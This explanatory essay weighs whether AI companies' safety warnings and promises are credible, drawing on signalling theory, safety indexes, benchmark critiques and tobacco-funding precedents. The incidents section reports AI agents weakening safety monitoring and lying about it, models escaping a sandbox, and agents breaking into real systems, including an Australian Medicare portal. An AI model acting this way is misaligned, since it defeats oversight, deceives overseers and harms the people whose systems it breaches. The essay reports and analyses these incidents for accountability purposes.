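A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker accepts a loss that an insincere speaker would avoid. Economists call such an act a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can learn something about a worker from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, because able workers find it easier to earn one. Similarly, the loss a speaker accepts is evidence of sincerity only if it would be harder for an insincere speaker to bear.

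Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that half of AI companies believe their own warnings:

- If warnings are free, every company may give one. A company that does so still has a 50% chance of being sincere.
- Suppose that 80% of sincere companies would delay a product over safety, but only 20% of insincere ones. Out of 100 companies, 40 sincere and 10 insincere ones would delay, so a company that delays has an 80% chance of being sincere.
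- If a delay is cheap enough for 60% of insincere companies, 30 of them would delay as well. The chance falls to 40 in 70, or about 57%.

OpenAI has given up some training time and computing power for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. The company's new safety monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), so the same computers would do about 17% less work.

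OpenAI also says that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training can free computers for paying customers, so this one may have hurt OpenAI's business less than usual. The same shortage makes the monitoring a stronger signal, because OpenAI can't serve customers with the computers it uses to watch a model.

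Anthropic announced its own sacrifices on 30 November, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

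Six weeks is a long time in the AI industry. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so even a company that didn't care about the public might want it. And outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have been ready to train in November.

Anthropic's other promise is a smaller sacrifice. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Amodei calls the wait a "first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

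Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but would prefer a pause in AI research, partly because it would "signal seriousness to China". The same reasoning applies to governments, since a rival state has even less reason than the public to believe a warning from people who give nothing up.

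Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the announcements. The rise makes it harder to describe the announcements as a large loss to the company's owners, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have feared a longer delay or liked something else that day.

### Limits on capability

In April, Altman had dismissed Amodei's warnings as marketing. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's own warning, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

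They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would bar companies from going below a certain number. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss (about 2.08 for a perplexity of 8).

OpenAI had already made a sacrifice by publishing its own scores on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing the information "at a real cost to itself". OpenAI published first, with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, which made the disclosure a greater sacrifice and more convincing.

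The proposed limits would require much more. A company that reached one would have to stop making its models better at prediction, perhaps for months, and forgo what it could have earned from the improvements. So far OpenAI has not committed to that loss. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

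Downes goes too far, because a proposal can come before its details. But when a company offers to accept limits only if its rivals do too, it gives up nothing until they agree, and it still looks responsible if they refuse. A sincere company might make the same offer, since stopping alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. OpenAI could distinguish itself from an insincere company by naming a numerical limit that its next model would otherwise exceed.

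Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Anthropic thus gave up the same kind of secret as OpenAI, but at less risk, because OpenAI, its main rival, had already published its figures.

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

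Kaplan's reservations could serve Anthropic's interests if the company expects to reach a limit on loss before its rivals do. But a limit on loss alone would leave a real gap, because a company could stop at the agreed number, keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and give up much less than it appeared to. An insincere company would gladly sign such an agreement, so a limit that also covered reinforcement learning would be better evidence that its signatories meant what they said.

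## Do AI companies' safety promises match what they do?

AI companies' actions match their safety promises only in part. By the end of 2024, there was published evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had taken at least three quarters of the steps they promised the White House in 2023. But by mid-2026, all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The scores that outsiders give companies mostly measure disclosure, because few people can see whether staff follow the published safety policies.

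### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before release, how it scores on safety tests, whether employees can safely report concerns, and what the company does for armed forces. Five of the companies also answered a survey.

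Seven outside experts in AI research and policy read the evidence and graded the companies from A to F against a fixed standard. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The table shows the overall results and four of the areas.

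| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | D | F |
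| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- | F |

The three leaders did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. This fits the suspicion that companies talk about safety better than they practise it. But existential safety is also harder than publishing the rules a company wants its model to follow, which any company can do, because no one has shown how to control a system more capable than people.

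The Index concludes that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Reviewers saw a gap between the public messages of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the political conduct of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's AI safety law, and for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. Elon Musk supported an earlier California safety bill, but his company xAI was silent on most policy questions.

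### Pledges to pause

Anthropic is not on that list, but the Index names it among four companies that retreated from promises to pause. Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its own safety requirements. In version 3.0 of its framework, it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also backtracked. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

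A company that rewrites a pledge before reaching the threshold has not broken it. But a promise to pause is meant to bind the company when pausing would be expensive, and it does little to constrain the company if it can be withdrawn as that moment approaches. The companies argue that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, which may be right, but they already had rivals when they made the pledges.

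Since the evidence for the Index was collected, OpenAI has paused training more than once and Anthropic has postponed its next model. Neither company waited for competitors to do the same, so both will sometimes stop even if others don't. But these pauses do not replace the old pledges, because each company chose when to pause and for how long.

### How far to trust the grades

The institute chose the indicators, and some of them reflect its own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could take every precaution and still oppose such a ban. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the method penalises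 companies like itself, whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls.

The reviewers' views probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank, since pessimistic reviewers are likely to give every company lower grades. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or split between As and Fs.

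A larger problem is that the reviewers worked mainly from public documents. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. A careful but secretive company could therefore get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes a lot. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

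### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and searched for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

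OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. Companies did worst on securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 got nothing for this, and the average was 17%. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, but this cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and the best scored two thirds, as it reports.)

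A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security could get a zero if it kept the details secret. Wang and colleagues say they credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point therefore shows that a company did something it had promised, but not that its conduct as a whole matched the promise.

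The results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe the companies of 2024, several model generations ago. The companies also promised to keep the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the European Union and several US states have since passed laws on advanced AI. But the study's main recommendation still applies: a voluntary commitment should specify what would count as keeping it, and the company should have to publish the evidence.

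### How a true number can mislead

The companies scored highest in the White House study on watermarking, which means marking audio and pictures as made by AI. They averaged 92.2%, and 14 of the 16 got full marks. But many of the companies made no audio or pictures and received the points automatically. The eight that did make audio or pictures averaged 83.9%. The 92.2% average is accurate, but someone who saw only that figure would overestimate how much work the companies had done.

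Safety benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, can mislead in a similar way. A company might train a larger model and announce that it scores higher on a test of truthfulness. If the test mostly measures general knowledge, the company may have done no safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give that name to presenting general improvements in ability as progress on safety, and they measured how easily it could happen.

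For their main results they used 26 chat models and proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They combined these into one ability score per model with principal component analysis, a method that gives most weight to the tests that best separate the models. This single score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.
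3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the ability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Suppose five models have the same order on ability and safety, except that the third and fourth swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%.

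The table shows some of the results. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
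| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS followed general ability about as closely as one math exam follows another. About half of the benchmarks in the study had this problem. The negative results matter as much, because a more capable model can improve on truthfulness while becoming more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

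The choice of formula can create the same confusion. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers a confidence of 70%. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, but the score also rewards getting more answers right. Take two invented models:

- One is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration error is 0. The Brier score adds 0.6 × 0.4 for its wrong answers, giving 0.24.
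- The other is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence. Its calibration error is (0.90 − 0.99)², or about 0.008. Adding 0.9 × 0.1 gives about 0.098.

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score, so a company could truthfully advertise that score as evidence of calibration even though the other model is better calibrated. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting calibration error on its own. Across language models, calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the Brier score.

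They also recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with general ability, and that benchmark designers look for safety properties that do not simply rise with ability. They say companies should claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than gains in ability would explain.

### Replies and later tests

Ren and his colleagues summarised the work online in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). A reader objected that the correlations might arise because newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training. Capability and safety could then rise together even if the benchmark measured safety well. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not show causes, depend on the models in the sample, and might not hold for later models.

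A high correlation undermines a company's claim to have put special effort into safety, but the improvement can still be worthwhile. A chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths is better for its users even if the improvement came from a larger model.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applied the recommendation to separate safety from ability. It distinguishes accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether its statements match those beliefs under pressure to lie). Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty fell (a correlation of −59.9%). A single "truthfulness" score that combined the two could have hidden the fall in honesty.

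*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks can rank the same AI agents' models in contradictory orders. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same when they compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On another benchmark, R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A model can score well on AgentHarm either by refusing harmful tasks or by attempting them and failing, so a weak model can look safe.

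R-Judge also shows how a scoring rule can reward a useless answer. Models tested on it judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch 100% of the unsafe records and be right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark's usual score combines those two rates, and the program would get 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

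In the newer study, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks across seven models, which seemed to show a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. A company that picks a handful of models for comparison can therefore produce an impressive pattern by accident.

### Staff and spending

Staff numbers are better evidence of a company's priorities than benchmarks, which measure the product, or statements of values, which cost nothing. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Olson saw a disturbing imbalance between spending on safety roles and on more powerful systems, but called the figure "a rough estimate".

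Any count of safety staff depends on who qualifies. An engineer who stops hackers from stealing a model may not have "safety" in their job title, while someone on a safety team may spend the day making the model more helpful. Ren and his colleagues warn that people often treat research as safety research just because a safety team produced it. A headcount also leaves out computing power, which is one of the largest costs of AI research, and it goes out of date quickly. The transfer of more than 100 Anthropic employees to safety work, reported in November, would noticeably change a total of a few hundred.

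Another option is to count publications. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to classify each as safety work or not, based on its title. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their capabilities work secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do.

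In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic, warning of risks. Such people know more than outsiders about how a company makes decisions, so their warnings deserve attention, though satisfied colleagues who stay rarely make the news.

The number of safety staff matters less if they have no authority. In the White House study, only Google and Inflection scored the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Ten people who can delay a launch may reduce risk more than 200 who can only recommend a delay. A large safety budget therefore does not prove that a company's products are safe, though a small one is good evidence that safety has a low priority.

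### The bill Anthropic circulated

Lobbying can reveal which rules a company would accept, especially when the company doesn't expect the public to read its proposals. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

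Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have examined companies and their models. The companies could have paid them, as long as the amount did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it. A federal judge, not an agency, would have decided whether to stop the model. The law would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

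The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and that it read like Anthropic's business interests "winning out". According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic in June to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. The company therefore had a commercial reason to want a high threshold, whether or not that explains the draft.

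Mowshowitz, who had praised OpenAI for publishing its perplexity scores, gave a more mixed verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no law, because it would have displaced so much state law. That displacement is also where the draft most resembles tobacco lobbying, since the Tobacco Institute had praised state laws that overrode stronger local ones. But the tobacco companies did not propose a federal power to take their own products off the market.

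Anthropic said that the draft reflected policies it had openly advocated since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said that congressional offices had wanted those ideas as a bill. He wrote that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development, were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people normally take a draft bill to be what its sponsor is asking for.

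Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its leaked bill on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei later said he had not read the text, his staff had gone beyond their task and the company had made mistakes.

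If Amodei's account is right, the draft is weak evidence of his personal sincerity. It is better evidence about the company, because the employees who speak for Anthropic in Congress found these terms acceptable. But a draft can be an opening offer, and lobbyists may ask for less than they want because they think Congress won't pass more. The final wording and Anthropic's response to stronger bills will be better evidence about the company, though none of this shows how dangerous its models are.

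### Reports of incidents

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported failures of their own, giving critics material they might never have found. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 20 October the company described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

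Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models, judging that they had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment, though outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's own investigation for that finding.

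The number of incidents a company publishes is a poor measure of its safety, because ranking companies by that number would reward concealment. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year and publishes 19, while another has 40 and publishes 2. The first would appear far worse, although it had half as many incidents and hid only one.

Outsiders sometimes detect activity that no company has reported. In October the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried to hack into a Canadian government website (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*). The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but the firm was not confident that OpenAI's agents were responsible this time. Canada said it had no indication that anyone had compromised its systems. Cases like this give a rough check on whether companies' own lists of incidents are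 complete, but only for incidents that leave traces outsiders can see.

Delays are easier to judge than totals. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". How much of the delay was OpenAI's fault depends on when the company discovered the breach. Either way, the government could not investigate the break-in for about three months. Anthropic's draft bill, by comparison, would have given evaluators three days to report an imminent danger.

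## What makes a safety programme independent of the company that pays for it?

A safety programme is independent of its sponsor when the sponsor cannot choose who runs it, decide what it studies, hold back its results or punish it by cutting its funding. Few company-funded programmes meet all these conditions. OpenAI's 2026 grants for research on teenagers and the AI Safety Fund both leave important decisions with their funders. Several AI companies pay for the AI Safety Fund jointly, and their industry body now manages it.

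### Eight criteria for tobacco money

In 2007, 30 people met in Austin, Texas, to discuss whether tobacco companies could ever pay for research that other scientists would trust. Some had accepted tobacco money themselves, and others thought no researcher on smoking should. The workshop led Cohen, Zeller and colleagues to propose eight criteria in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs* (2009):

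1. **Transparency and independence:** the programme publishes its deadlines, scoring criteria and reviewers' names, and no reviewer works for the industry.
2. **Competition:** expert reviewers choose projects on scientific merit, not personal connections.
3. **Data and publication:** researchers own their data and may publish what they find.
4. **Research agenda:** nobody with a stake in the results decides which questions get money.
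5. **Governance:** a board of respected people with no ties to the sponsor runs the programme and does not need the sponsor's approval.
6. **Conflicts of interest:** the programme enforces a written policy for applicants and reviewers. The policy prohibits some ties outright, such as owning shares in a company whose product one is testing.
7. **Publicity:** the sponsor gains as little as possible in public relations at the expense of public health.
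8. **Feasibility:** the arrangement has a realistic chance of coming about.

Control over the research agenda is easy to overlook, because a sponsor who sets the agenda can get favourable results even from honest scientists. Tobacco companies paid leading academics to study other causes of cancer and heart disease. Each study could be sound while together they drew attention away from cigarettes.

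A sponsor can publicise its funding whatever the research finds, and the publicity criterion covers this benefit. Tobacco companies, for example, mentioned their gifts to universities in court and to legislators.

Cohen and colleagues used the criteria to compare four ways to fund research. A special tax or licence fee did best on independence, because companies have no say over the money and cannot easily take credit for it. California has funded research from a tobacco tax for many years. But a legislature has to pass such a tax, and might give the industry seats on the oversight panel as a compromise. Court-ordered payments also did well, but somebody has to win or settle a lawsuit first.

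Voluntary gifts through a third party came next. Tobacco companies had tried this several times, and it had failed largely because the third party was not truly independent. Direct gifts to universities were the easiest to arrange and offered the least protection. In general, the arrangements that public-health researchers found more acceptable were harder to set up.

### Deciding whether to accept the money

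A researcher who receives an offer usually cannot redesign the programme and can only accept or refuse. Adams (2007) wrote for people in that position, in health, research and community organisations that the tobacco, alcohol and gambling industries might fund. A research integrity website at the University of Hong Kong explains his scheme, known as PERIL after its five parts:

- **Purpose:** how far the aims of the funder and the recipient diverge. Ontario's state liquor monopoly, which spends profits on research, poses less of a problem than a private distiller because it also has a public role.
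- **Extent:** how much the recipient depends on the money. A young scientist whose whole salary comes from an industry body has a strong reason to keep it happy.
- **Relevant harm:** how dangerous the product is. Lottery tickets generally cause fewer problems than electronic gambling machines.
- **Identifiers:** how visibly the gift connects the funder's name with good work. An acknowledgement at the end of a paper does less for the funder than a press release.
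- **Link:** how directly the money reaches the recipient. An intermediary with no major conflict of its own can reduce the recipient's sense of obligation.

An offer that rates high on all five carries what Adams calls a very high level of "moral jeopardy". The scheme does not weight the ratings or set a passing score, so two people could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether to accept the offer.

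The website also assesses an offer of Philip Morris money. The money would arrive indirectly and the funder would not restrict publication, which counts in the offer's favour. The analysis still finds incompatible aims, a risk of dependence, harm to the public if cigarette sales continue, a risk to the recipient's reputation and a possible political benefit to Philip Morris. Using an intermediary mainly improves the last of the five ratings, so it cannot by itself make an offer acceptable.

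### Keeping the industry out

The World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco goes further than either set of criteria, because it is meant to keep the industry out of health policy altogether. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Guidelines that member countries adopted in 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health.

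The guidelines make eight recommendations to governments. Governments should raise awareness of the industry's interference, limit their contacts with companies and disclose the rest. They should reject partnerships and voluntary agreements, prevent conflicts of interest among officials, and require accurate information from companies. They should also regulate activities that companies call socially responsible, give the industry no preferential treatment, and apply the same rules to state-owned tobacco companies. A government that followed this advice could not have let its education ministry join a cigarette maker's youth programme or sent police officers to deliver "We Card" kits.

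Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri argue for this approach in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, using Britain as their main example. In 1972 the British government reached a voluntary agreement with the tobacco industry that allowed cigarette packs to carry "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Britain did not require health warnings until 1991, after a European directive, and those warnings covered only 6% of the pack. A 1989 planning document written for a large tobacco company showed that the companies knew such voluntary agreements were ineffective.

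Gilmore and her colleagues would apply the same rule to alcohol, gambling, food and other industries. They argue that the conflict arises from a company's duty to make a profit, while the product only determines how much harm follows. An affected company should therefore have no part in developing a policy. Officials might consult it later about how to carry out the policy, but only when strictly necessary and in public.

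The British history is good evidence that voluntary agreements delayed effective rules. It is weaker evidence that excluding the industry caused the later progress, since European law and public opinion were changing too. The general argument for exclusion would also apply to vaccine makers, who seek profit as much as cigarette makers do, but a health ministry could hardly plan a vaccination programme without them. It also matters how much a company's profit depends on harm, and in that respect most AI products resemble vaccines more than cigarettes.

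### When only the company has the evidence

Excluding companies does the most harm when they hold evidence that outsiders cannot freely get, such as unreleased models and records of how teenagers use a chatbot.

Thomas Eissenberg, who helped write the 2009 criteria, argued that tobacco companies should pay for tests of their new products, because otherwise the public would be subsidising the companies. Public money was also scarce. Tobacco caused almost 30% of cancer deaths in the United States, but the National Cancer Institute spent only 2.3% of its 2003 budget on tobacco research.

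These are good reasons to make companies contribute, but a company can contribute without running the programme. A government can collect the money as a tax and require companies by law to provide the evidence. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to supply information about their chatbots, as the blog SmarterArticles (2026) recounts in *The Experiment Already Running*. The orders covered statistics on sensitive conversations with minors and descriptions of the safeguards companies had tested.

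Legal orders have limits too. A regulator may keep what it learns confidential, and a company ordered to hand over records need not help anyone interpret them. Many questions about AI will also need an answer before a legislature enacts a tax or a right of access. For these, the realistic choice is often between company-funded research and no research, so the terms of the funding matter a great deal.

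### Three institutions

Three bodies that took industry money show how much those terms matter. The American Legacy Foundation ran the "truth" campaign against smoking. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution, and Cohen and colleagues suggest it as a model for tobacco research. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017.

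| | American Legacy Foundation | Health Effects Institute | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Cigarette companies, under the 1998 settlement | Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency | Philip Morris International alone, until 2023 |
| **Who appoints the leaders** | Associations of state officials choose six directors, who choose five more | A board independent of the sponsors oversees the institute | The first president made a private arrangement with the company before the launch |
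| **Who sets the questions** | The foundation, within limits in the settlement | The institute's research committee, after hearing from sponsors and others | The foundation, within a purpose settled before its launch |
| **Who can stop the money** | Nobody at will, but the largest guaranteed payments ended in 2003 | Sponsors, usually only when a five-year contract ends | The company, which repeatedly cut its payments and ended the pledge in 2023 |

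The American Legacy Foundation had the strongest protection against its funders, because a legal settlement prevented the companies from stopping payment when they disliked an advertisement. The companies had negotiated one restriction, which barred the foundation from using its main education fund for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company. Lorillard argued that the foundation's "truth" campaign broke this rule, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

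The settlement protected the foundation's freedom to criticise better than its funding. After 2003, the companies owed the largest payments only if the settlement's signatories together held at least 99.05% of the American cigarette market. They fell short, so those payments stopped. The foundation had been independent enough to run a campaign that researchers associate with less teenage smoking, but it could not keep the campaign at its original size.

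The Health Effects Institute depends on voluntary contributions, so in principle it is more exposed. Sponsors and other interested groups can comment on a draft research plan, but a committee of the institute makes the final decisions. A five-year contract also makes it hard for a sponsor to withdraw over a single study. Having both a regulator and the companies it regulates as sponsors probably helps too, because they seldom want the same answer. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two large American studies that had linked air pollution to earlier death. It confirmed their main results, which strengthened the case for tighter limits on pollution.

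Cohen and colleagues, who wrote the 2009 criteria, had a conflict of interest in recommending the institute because one of them worked for it. They also warned that tobacco might need different arrangements, partly because no agency regulated the American tobacco industry the way the Environmental Protection Agency regulated vehicles.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World made the best promises of independence but had the worst structure for it. The trade magazine Tobacco Asia reported at its launch that it would have an independent research agenda, ownership of its data, freedom to publish and strict protection against conflicts of interest. These promises closely follow the criteria that Cohen and colleagues published eight years earlier.

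In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2018) examined the foundation's founding documents and found "multiple loopholes", especially on conflicts of interest. They thought better bylaws would not have been enough. The foundation's purpose and its first president, Derek Yach, both came out of a private arrangement that the company paid for. If a company funds a programme whose purpose and leader already suit it, it may never need to interfere afterwards.

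The company also cut the foundation's funding. It had pledged $80 million a year for 12 years, but Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* reports that it paid $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022. The two sides also revised their agreement in 2020, changing a promise of freedom from "influence" to one of freedom from "improper influence". The cuts show that the company was able to punish the foundation by reducing its funding, though they do not prove that it was doing so.

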